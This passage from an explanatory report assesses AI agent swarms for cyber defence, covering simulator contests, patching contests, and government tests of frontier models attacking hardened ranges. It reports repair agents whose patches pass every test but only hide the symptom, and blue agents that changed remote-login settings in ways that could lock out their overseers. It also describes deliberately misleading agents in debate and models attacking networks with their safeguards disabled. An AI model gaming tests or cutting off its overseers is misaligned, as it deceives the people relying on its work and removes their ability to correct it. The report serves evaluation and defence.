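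| Messages per round | 2,000 | 2,040, of which the top receives 40 | 20,000, or about 4 million if every agent messages every other |
| A node fails | Losing the monitor stops the defence until a replacement starts | Losing a coordinator cuts off its group | The remaining agents carry on |
| A node lies | A lying monitor can misdirect every agent | A lying coordinator can hide or invent an intrusion in its group | A few liars can outvote the honest agents around them |

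The time agents spend deciding usually limits a swarm more than bandwidth does. In *A Distributed Intrusion Detection System Using Cooperating Agents* (2011), agents arranged in a hierarchy used on average no more than 5% of a 100-megabit network, which is slow by today's standards. Castro and colleagues found that teams of agents running on a small language model took about 100 times as long as teams running policies trained for the task. Newer models may narrow the gap, but another layer of deliberation is still likely to delay a swarm more than another layer of messages.

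A tree of agents can also recover quickly when a coordinator fails. In *Blackbird*, Arnoldi, Merli and colleagues describe monitoring software whose agents elect their own coordinators. Each agent scores itself on qualities such as reliability and spare computing power, and the highest scorer in a group becomes coordinator. If it fails, the others turn to the next agent on a list they already hold. In simulations, the agents rebuilt the tree in under 150 milliseconds on average, even when 90% of them had failed.

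Blackbird, however, is built for trusted environments. An intruder who captures one agent could have it report an excellent score and be elected coordinator. Lying agents are harder to tolerate than failed ones because they keep voting. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that if messages carry no signatures, agents can guarantee agreement only when more than two-thirds of them are honest. In the hospital, if a workstation is cut off once three neighbours report it, an intruder who has captured three machines could cut off any workstation that borders all three. Requiring six reports makes this harder, but also delays the response to a real intrusion.

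How agents reach a group answer affects how much damage liars can do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten language-model agents answer two-choice questions and instructed some of them to mislead. When the agents debated, they got 74% right with one misleading agent and 44% with nine. When they bet on the answers instead, accuracy fell only from 68% to 60%. Debate worked better while most agents were honest, but it also let the dishonest ones persuade the rest.

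### A hierarchical design and its test

*cyberSPADE* (Alba Torres, Rebollo and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*) sets out a full hierarchy of agents. A monitor agent on a supervisor machine reasons about the whole system. On the machines that do the daily work, a deployer agent starts worker agents as needed. The workers form swarms with separate jobs: defending the network and its machines, looking for anomalies, collecting forensic evidence, and restoring what an attack has damaged. They take orders from the monitor over a secured channel, using a protocol originally designed for instant messaging.

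In the hospital, the monitor might receive an anomaly report about the billing server and order forensic workers to copy the evidence. Once they had finished, it would send recovery workers to restore the server. This keeps workers simple and makes it clear who gave each order, but it also concentrates the risk in the monitor.

The test covered only a small part of this. A swarm of network defenders scanned for open ports, the numbered entry points through which programs accept connections, and was substantially faster than Nmap, a standard scanning tool. But everything ran on one machine, and a reviewer objected in the journal's published peer-review record that beating a single scanner shows little about the communication protocol. The reviewer asked for comparisons with other distributed defences across several virtual machines, and later accepted the work as an experimental framework.

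The objection is sound, because dividing a scan among several workers usually makes it faster, whatever protocol they use. Arnoldi and colleagues saw the same effect in Blackbird, where going from 10 agents to 40 cut a scan of about a million addresses from roughly 30 seconds to under 10. The cyberSPADE test measured how fast agents can scan. It included no intruder to recognise and no response to agree on, so it is better evidence that the software runs than that the hierarchy can defend a network.

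### Attacks that look harmless one request at a time

Attackers can divide their work too. The hospital's appointment website might block any visitor who makes a hundred requests a minute. If ten thousand visitors each make three ordinary requests, none of them breaks the rule, but together they could work out how the site numbers its patients.

Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, tested whether a defender can detect this kind of reconnaissance from the traffic alone. They built an imitation municipal web service on an isolated network and sent it traffic from 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 identities, each making three valid requests. Of the eleven kinds of traffic, seven were attacks and four were benign, including bulk downloads and broad browsing that could easily look suspicious. They ran each kind of traffic ten times with each number of identities, for a total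 of 440 runs and 3,666,300 requests. The detectors had data on what passed through the service's gateway, but not on which identities were working together.

One detector compared each batch of requests with statistical profiles of benign traffic and of two attack patterns used in training. It caught all 80 runs of those two patterns and raised no false alarms in 160 benign runs. It caught only 3% of the runs that used five other patterns not used in training, such as slowing down, mixing in requests for popular pages, or hiding the attackers among ordinary visitors.

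A second detector kept a running total, using a method called CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Λₜ)

Λₜ measures how much better batch t fits the attack profile than the benign profile. It is positive when the batch looks like an attack and negative when it looks benign. A single slightly odd batch barely changes the total C, but a long series of them pushes it over the alarm threshold. CUSUM caught 75% of the familiar attacks and 20.5% of the unfamiliar ones, with false alarms in 1.25% of benign runs. A variant that combined several kinds of evidence was better at detecting larger attacking swarms. It was not useful against swarms of 10 or 100 identities but caught 86% of attacks with 10,000.

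These results make a good case for pooling evidence, since no rule about individual visitors would have caught any of these attacks. They are much less encouraging about how to use the pooled evidence. Detection by a combined detector fell from 28.9% to 8.2% when it included measurements of how the identities divided the work among themselves, even though these sound like the best clue to a coordinated attack.

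If attacks and benign traffic are equally common, no detector can be more accurate than ½(1 + D), where D measures how different the two kinds of traffic are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If attackers imitate ordinary visitors perfectly, D is 0 and no detector can do better than random guessing. The defender would then need a defence other than traffic analysis, such as requiring visitors to log in or revealing less in each reply.

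The identities in SwarmReconGuard followed scripts, so the experiment does not show how well adaptive agents would hide. It used one artificial service, and the researchers marked where each run began and ended, information defenders would not have in a real attack. All the traffic also passed through a single gateway, which made it easy to pool the evidence. If the same attackers spread their requests evenly across forty hospitals, each hospital would hold a fortieth of the evidence, and the defenders would have to share data to combine it.

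### What a second opinion is worth

Swarms can also use agreement between agents to remove false alarms, which are the main problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the hospital's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and an agent catches 99% of the malicious events but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

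A swarm could require a second, equally accurate agent to flag the same event before anyone acts. If the two agents make mistakes independently, the chance that both wrongly flag a harmless event is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million. About 10 false alarms remain, and the swarm loses only one true alarm. But if the second agent repeats half of the first one's errors, about 5,000 false alarms remain.

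| What triggers an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Either of two independent agents | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Both agents, errors independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Both agents, 1% of errors repeated | 98 | 110 | 47% |
| Both agents, half of errors repeated | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

Even a 1% overlap in two agents' errors produces eleven times as many false alarms as full independence. One agent's alarm is 990 times as likely for a malicious event as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds that the event is malicious by 990. A second agent's alarm multiplies those odds by 990 again if its errors are independent, but by only about two if it repeats half of the first agent's errors.

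In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated that if intrusions account for 20 of a million daily log records, only two-thirds of a detector's alarms will be real, even if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags just one harmless record in 100,000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) concluded that the problem persists, and noted that the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's day could not achieve a false-alarm rate below about one in a thousand, the rate assumed for the hospital.

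Another approach is to wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, and analyses rules for how long to wait. But the intruder may act in the meantime, and criminal intruders now spread beyond the first machine after 29 minutes on average.

### Many copies of one model

The cheapest way to build a swarm is to run the same language model many times, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured this with their question-answering agents. If N agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the group is worth roughly this many independent agents:

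N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten honest agents running on the same small model had a correlation (ρ) of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. In tests with up to 40 agents, accuracy stayed flat at about the level of one agent working alone.

They traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Across models from different makers, the correlation averaged 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. These were small models answering questions about common misconceptions, so the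 numbers will not carry over exactly to intrusion detection. But requiring two agents to agree would remove false alarms as well as the hospital example requires only if the correlation between them were tiny.

Using different companies' models may help less than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. All three models are scored against the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes even independent forecasters' errors in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a similar concern about such measurements in general, since models that all fail on hard questions will seem to agree too much unless the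 comparison accounts for difficulty.

The remedy for a shared false alarm depends on its cause. If two agents misjudge an event because their models learned the same faulty pattern, a different model may help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) observes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases, though standard training often fails to produce that variety. If a harmless event looks malicious in the login records, another model reading those records will probably make the same mistake, so the second agent needs different information, such as the staff rota or the maintenance schedule. The benign triggers that Yang and colleagues counted are of this second kind.

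A swarm built on one model can cover more machines and work faster than a single agent, but its designers shouldn't count ten matching verdicts as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Trust between organisations

One administrator installs every agent inside the hospital and can vouch for it, but no such person can vouch for agents from other organisations. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) allows for groups of agents that are either open or closed to new members. A closed group is safer, but a national defence like Cyber Shield must let hospitals, banks and water companies join and leave.

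Agents could prove their identity with the technology that secures websites. Each agent holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. When the water company's agent sends a warning, it signs the message with its secret key, and the hospital's agent checks the signature with the public key. A certificate from an authority that both organisations trust links that public key to the water company. The hospital's agent also has to check that the certificate is still valid, and that the message is recent so an attacker can't replay last month's warning.

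This makes the authority a target. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued themselves false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers had to stop trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones. If a swarm's authority failed in the same way, honest agents would lose contact with each other until they had new certificates.

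Verifying an agent's identity does not settle what it may do. Addington's *From Playbooks to Decisions* proposes a protocol in which a hunter proposes an action, a policy agent authorises it and a responder executes it, leaving a record that people can audit. Two organisations could split these roles, with the water company's agent acting as a hunter for the hospital and the hospital keeping the other two roles. The hospital would then have to investigate a false warning, but the warning could not by itself disable an account.

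Even after verifying who sent a warning, the hospital's agent must decide how much to trust it, because an intruder who controls the water company's agent can also sign messages. The hospital's agent can search its own records for the internet address named in the warning. It also needs to know the original source of the information. If forty hospitals report the same address because they all subscribe to one threat feed, their reports amount to one piece of evidence. Agents can count them as one if the signed messages name their original source.

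Agents can also weigh each sender by its past accuracy. But a new member has no record, and an attacker could build a good record by sending true warnings for months before sending a false one.

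## How well do automated defenders perform in tests and in use?

Automated defenders have strong results at finding flaws in source code but are less reliable at repairing them. Almost all the evidence that they can fight an intruder on a live network comes from simulators. This is a problem for proposals to use defensive swarms, because the argument about speed mostly concerns what happens during an intrusion.

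### Defending a simulated network

Researchers use simulators because they can't train an agent against live intrusions on a working network such as a hospital's. The best-known tests are the CAGE Challenges, public contests supported by a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three. In the first two, one agent defended a small office network, and in the third a team of agents protected a group of drones.

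Early contest winners prevented nearly all the damage. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a winning entry that lost about eight points over 100 steps against the harder of two attackers, under rules that deducted ten points for every step an operational server was compromised. But *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the first contest's winners trained one policy against each of the two attackers, and then a third to choose between them. A hospital can't prepare its defenders this way because it doesn't know exactly which intruder it will face.

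CAGE Challenge 4, from 2024, is larger. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues write in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they designed it to test whether teams of learning agents can protect an enterprise network too big for one agent. The attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network. Five agents defend seven other sections, each with up to 16 machines, and each agent sees only its own part. Simulated staff use the network and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. Some alarms are false, and some attacks raise no alarm.

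A blue agent can inspect a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine to a clean state, set up a decoy or block traffic between zones. Restoring takes five steps. The team loses points when staff cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine, so a perfect score is zero. The final score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

The first four scores in the table below come from *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025). The other three come from *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the contest. The last column compares each score with that of an undefended network.

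| Defender | Average score | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,650 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Five standard learned agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| One transferable agent, copied into all five positions | −2,048 | 69% |
| KEEP, fifth in the contest | −194 | 97% |
| H-MARL Expert, released after the contest | −130 | 98% |
| Contest winner | −114 | 98% |

Later researchers mostly compare their work with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, because none of the four teams that beat KEEP released its code.

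#### What the scores leave out

The audit found several reasons to be careful with the best scores, which look close to perfect. The simulator deducts a point whenever an agent orders a machine restored, a penalty missing from the contest's published reward tables. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so most of H-MARL's advantage comes from ordering fewer restores. A hospital would value that, since a machine is out of use while it is being restored, but it doesn't show that H-MARL is better at stopping intruders.

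Chance also affects the rankings. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same policy on the same 100 episodes could differ by 15 points, while fewer than five points separated first place from second. After fixing faults in KEEP's training program, they retrained it three times and got scores ranging from −317 to −190. A published score may therefore come from a lucky training run.

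KEEP also restored many uncompromised machines. It carried out about 77 restores per episode, and the attacker was on the machine in only 46% of cases, compared with 19% if machines were picked at random. About 42 restores per episode were therefore unnecessary, and in a hospital each one would take a working computer away from someone.

Rice and colleagues built their audit tools to study what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender. They found that if an order reaches an agent that is still busy with its last action, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error. The supervisor in their tests was a simple rule that knew where the attacker was and ordered restores. When it didn't check whether agents were busy, only 61% of its orders took effect with KEEP and 36% with H-MARL. Waiting until the agent was free improved scores against an especially disruptive attacker by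 173 and 316 points per episode, respectively. The fault is specific to this simulator, but any swarm under human supervision needs a way to make sure that the supervisors' orders take effect.

#### Attackers that behave differently

The standard attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 chooses its actions according to fixed probabilities. When Rice and colleagues adjusted it to spend more of its time disrupting machines it already controlled, the defenders KEEP and H-MARL both lost about six times as many points. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843.

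In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to beat particular defenders. A small language model read summaries of earlier attempts and proposed a new strategy, which a second model turned into a program to run in the simulator. On average, four CAGE 4 defenders performed 628% worse against this attacker than against the standard one. At that rate, a defender that normally lost 190 points would lose about 1,400. The trained attacker learned to avoid decoys, which the scripted attackers never did. In a second simulator, CyberWheel, the trained attacker eliminated more than 99% of the defender's reward.

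The attacker kept learning while the defenders stayed the same, so retraining the defenders would probably recover some of the loss. But a defender that a hospital buys will also stay the same between updates, and an attacker who obtains a copy can practise against it in private. Contest scores against a fixed attacker are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well these agents would do against a capable attacker.

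### Moving to a different network

Most defenders built with machine learning work only on the network they were trained on, because their number of inputs and possible actions depends on how many machines the network has. If the hospital opened a ward with thirty new computers, it would have to retrain its agents.

Dudman and Bull, of the British company Riskaware, designed an agent that avoids this. It turns what it observes into a graph of machines and connections, then condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however large the network is. It uses these numbers to choose one of five general actions, such as doing nothing or restoring the most compromised machine. A separate step then uses the alarms to work out which machine is the most compromised.

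The same trained agent can work in any part of the network. Copies of it in all five positions avoided 69% of the loss, compared with 58% for five standard agents each trained for one position. The copies were also less disruptive, acting on 6–7% of steps, while the standard agents acted on about a third.

However, the agent trained on the same five sections of the network that it later defended. The experiment shows that one agent can handle sections of different sizes and layouts, but it did not test the agent on an unfamiliar network. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra experience gained by training in all five sections at once.

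Dudman and Bull's agent also lost about ten times as many points as KEEP, which was built for the contest. The comparison is a little unfair to their agent, because they limited it to information and actions that they thought a real network would provide. They recommend testing it next on an imitation network with a real intrusion detector, where it would advise people without acting itself.

### Language models as defenders

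Language models already contain a good deal of information about networks and attacks, so using them might avoid the need to train a new agent for every network. They can also explain their choices. Castro and colleagues compared a team of agents running on GPT-4o-mini with a retrained version of KEEP. Across several attackers, the language models averaged −2,547, a worse score than KEEP's −493. Against one attacker that concentrated on disrupting important machines, the language models did worse than no defence at all, although the researchers partly blame the scoring.

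The language models set up decoys and inspected machines, but avoided restoring them. The instructions may have caused this, because they warned that restoring a machine would disrupt its users. The instructions also left out the scoring rules and the option to wait. The models sometimes made mistakes, such as misreading which agent had sent a warning.

Each test covered only two episodes, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. When a single language model joined four learned agents, o3-mini lost fewer points than GPT-4o-mini but took longer to decide.

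*Ask the Expert* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a language model guide a learned defender through the defender's rewards. Its tests use the first two CAGE Challenges, which have a network of only 13 machines. Tests of current language models on larger networks, with attackers that adapt, would be much more informative.

### Finding and repairing flaws

Agents that look for flaws are easier to test because researchers can give them real software without endangering anyone's network. Researchers can also check most findings directly. If an agent finds an input that crashes a program, for example, anyone can confirm it by running the program again with that input.

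In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, the first large contest for automated defenders, seven systems attacked one another's programs and patched their own. Systems lost points if their patches broke or slowed a program. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by the team that won DARPA's later contest, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept because the programs were simplified and ran on an artificial system. The 2016 winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

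#### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, tested automated defenders on real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organisers' records. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours on software that included the Wireshark network analyser and the curl download tool. The scored tasks contained 63 flaws, most of which experts had written for the contest so that language models could not have seen them in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, and the organisers later checked the patches by hand (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

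According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The winner, Team Atlanta, found 43 and patched 31. A human expert would usually charge far more for the same work, so the result is impressive even if some of the flaws were easy.

Zhang and colleagues tried fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. It found 30 of 40 flaws in programs written in C, but only 4 of 23 in Java. The contest systems found another 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, probably mostly because they used language models. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system had received a recent change to the software and only had to search the changed part. This suits a software company that checks each new version before release, but searching millions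 of lines of old code is harder.

The rankings reflected reliability more than skill. Team Atlanta scored 393 points and the runner-up 219, mostly because Team Atlanta's system kept working. One Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may explain why two strong rivals fell behind. Another team's system ran out of memory early and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using ordinary techniques could have finished in the top three if it had been reliable. A swarm that protects a hospital would have to run for years, so crashes within six days on well-funded cloud computers are a bad sign.

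#### Patches that pass every test

A patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler repair agents the inputs that triggered each flaw, and had experts review the patches that passed. The experts found that 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's were wrong. The figure was typically 16–21% for the more accurate contest systems, although one team submitted only correct patches by filtering them strictly.

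Some of these patches hid the symptom. When a program could loop forever, for example, agents capped the number of loops without fixing the cause. Others introduced a new fault, as when a patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges. A hospital that installed a patch like that in its scan viewer might not notice the fault for weeks.

The contest also left out the stage that takes hospitals longest, because nobody installed the agents' patches on a working system. The agents had the source code and ready-made test programs, but the hospital's gateway probably runs on code that only its maker can see. An agent might help the maker write a patch sooner, but the hospital would still need to find a night when it could take the gateway offline.

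#### Flaws in real software

The contest systems also found 25 real flaws in ten open-source projects, none planted by the organisers, and patched 12 of the flaws. These flaws are better evidence than the planted ones because nobody chose them to suit the test. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so the share that the systems found is unknown.

Google's Big Sleep, an agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found a flaw in the database software SQLite in 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it before the affected code was released. In July 2025 Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that attackers were about to use, after the company's threat researchers noticed signs that an attack was being prepared. This is Google's own account, but it is one of the few reported cases in which an agent helped to remove a zero-day before an attack. In November 2025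 Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the software behind its Safari browser. Apple's credit is more persuasive than Google's own announcements because the two companies are competitors.

CodeMender, another Google agent, writes patches. Google said in October 2025 that it had sent 72 of the agent's security fixes to open-source projects over six months, some for software with millions of lines of code. People reviewed every patch before Google sent it. CodeMender's accuracy cannot be compared with that of the contest systems without the number of patches that reviewers rejected. The review also shows that Google did not yet trust the agent to change software alone.

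All these results come from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need testing for wrong patches, which may be harder to spot when a model writes more convincing code.

### Attacking and defending at once

In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams get identical copies of a vulnerable machine, and each tries to protect its own copy and break into the other's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used this format to compare how well agents attack and defend. They ran 23 15-minute matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, which gives 46 attempts at each role.

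Defence looks far ahead when the only requirement is to patch something. The lead disappears once services have to stay up.

| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red agent gains access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Blue agent patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Blue agent patches, and services stay up throughout | 11 | 23.9% |
| Services also stay up and no intruder gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

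Of the 25 blue agents that patched a flaw, 14 were on teams whose services went down at some point, though the patches did not always cause the outages. Blue agents also often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, including those that control remote login. An agent that changed the remote login settings in the hospital could lock out the staff who might have corrected it.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defence are roughly equal under the stricter definitions, because the remaining differences are not statistically significant. But with so few matches, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. Under the strictest definition, the results are compatible with anything from a four-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

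The rates also measure different things. Blue agents began with full administrator access to the machine they were protecting, while red agents began with only an address. Patching one flaw is easier than defending a machine, since an intruder can use another flaw. But the strictest definition of success slightly understates how well defenders did. No one broke into 33 of the 46 machines, but most of these do not count as successes because the blue agent patched nothing or a service went down. Some stayed safe only because the attacker was incompetent.

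People sometimes had to step in and redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully autonomous. The matches were also very short, at fifteen minutes, and only one red agent gained full control of a machine. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this type. Even so, its finding about uptime is easier to believe because it weakens the case for such tools.

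*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) compares models in 20-minute matches on ten machines, with one red and one blue agent on each team. Wins and losses are useful for choosing a model, but they combine attack and defence, so a team can win because its red agent attacks well even if its blue agent defends poorly. It would be more useful for a hospital to know how often the blue agent kept intruders out and how long each service was unavailable.

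### Defenders in use

Many organisations already let software respond to attacks, but it usually follows fixed procedures. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned how to respond through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for KEEP and H-MARL. Language-model agents are more common in security centres, but mainly as advisers. In Kohgadai's survey, described earlier, no respondent gave AI full autonomy, so there is hardly any field experience with the kind of swarm governments are planning.

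The best field data on advisers come from companies that sell them. In 2024 Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu studied organisations that had adopted the company's Security Copilot, an assistant based on language models. Adoption was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve an incident. The researchers acknowledged that they could not prove the assistant caused the fall, since an organisation that buys a new tool may also be hiring staff or improving its procedures.

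Microsoft also ran a randomised trial, which avoids this problem by giving the assistant to some analysts and not others. Experienced analysts who had it were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. But they were working on prepared exercises, so the trial didn't test decisions with real consequences, such as whether to cut off a server that doctors were using.

IBM, which also sells security products, reported in 2025 that organisations using AI and automation extensively took 80 fewer days to identify and contain a breach. It is hard to know how much of this is due to AI, because organisations that can afford extensive automation can usually afford more analysts and better records, and either would shorten a breach.

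Official figures would be more trustworthy, but the British government's mostly count flaws that its AI tools have found, not changes in how quickly its networks detect or contain intruders. Cyber Shield could provide that evidence, and publishing it would matter more than any simulator score. The government could introduce agents at randomly chosen hospitals first, compare how long hospitals with and without them took to detect and contain intrusions, and count how often the agents cut off something harmless.

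The evidence so far supports more trust in agents for some tasks than for others. Software makers have good reason to run agents over their source code now, as long as a person reviews each patch. Security centres can reasonably use agents to investigate alerts, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. A hospital has much less reason to let agents restore machines or cut off servers unattended, because one of the best-known learned defenders was wrong about half the machines it restored in a simulation.

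## What can automated attackers do?

An attacking agent is easier to test than a defending one because it usually either takes control of a machine or clearly fails. Testing a defender also requires checking whether legitimate users could still log in while it worked. Two of the strongest models, tested without their usual safeguards, can now take over a small but well-protected imitation network without human help. They did this on a network that nobody was monitoring. The real intrusions that companies and governments have reported are cruder. Most relied on known flaws or stolen passwords, and the agents worked fast but made little effort to hide.

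### From single flaws to whole networks

In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether a team of language-model agents could exploit flaws that nobody had described to them. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a planning agent explored a website, and a manager agent then sent in specialists, each equipped for one type of flaw. With five tries at each of 15 flaws, the team exploited eight, while a single agent exploited three. The flaws were already public, so they were not true zero-days, but they had come to light after the model's training data ended, and the researchers withheld the descriptions.

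That team ran on GPT-4, which is now far behind newer models. AISI found that models in 2023 could handle apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started to complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year.

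Success at single tasks doesn't guarantee success at a whole intrusion, because errors accumulate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one. If it can't retry a failed step, it will finish the attack only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). To finish 60% of the time, it needs to be more than 98% reliable at each step, or good at recovering from its mistakes.

AISI therefore tests models on cyber ranges, which are isolated imitation networks for practising attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI said that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI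 Safety Institute*.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI noted that large jumps in capability do not always require a new model release, so an assessment can go out of date while the model keeps the same name.

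### The test behind the NCSC's December warning

On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned organisations to reassess their risk. Its main evidence was AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, released the same day, in which two OpenAI models broke into the hardest cyber range the institute had built.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. AISI planted a route for the attacker to find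 in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI gave it no further help. The results come from Zorz and from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a trade site's account of both publications.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
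|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026, so the success rate rose from zero to 100% within a few months. Twelve runs is a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

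AISI was as impressed by the models' methods as by their scores. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time it was used.

#### What was missing from the range

Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but no analyst or defensive agent watched the alerts or responded to them. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a network with active defenders.

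The models took hours, while human criminals typically break out in under half an hour. At the speeds in Kohgadai's survey, a hospital's analysts would have had time to stop even the fastest run if one of the agent's experiments had raised an alert that they took seriously. That is a big condition, since many alerts are never investigated.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. A fault in the range's router gave the models more initial access to internal services than AISI had intended. AISI turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so the public versions may refuse the same work.

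But in some ways the range was harder to attack than most real networks. It had no staff to deceive, no cloud accounts and no forgotten old systems, while the hospital has all three. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warns against treating this result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It expects that defenders could usually detect such attacks. These conclusions seem about right, although the test supports the claim about detection less than the claim about compromise, because nobody in the test was trying to detect anything.

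The NCSC also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach a similar level during 2027. It bases this on AISI's finding that these models trail the best ones by four to six months. It wants organisations to take what systems they can off the internet and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". For the hospital, that would mean taking the staff gateway offline the day the patch arrives.

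### Stealth and unfamiliar flaws

Private tests help show where the models are weaker. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several types of short challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
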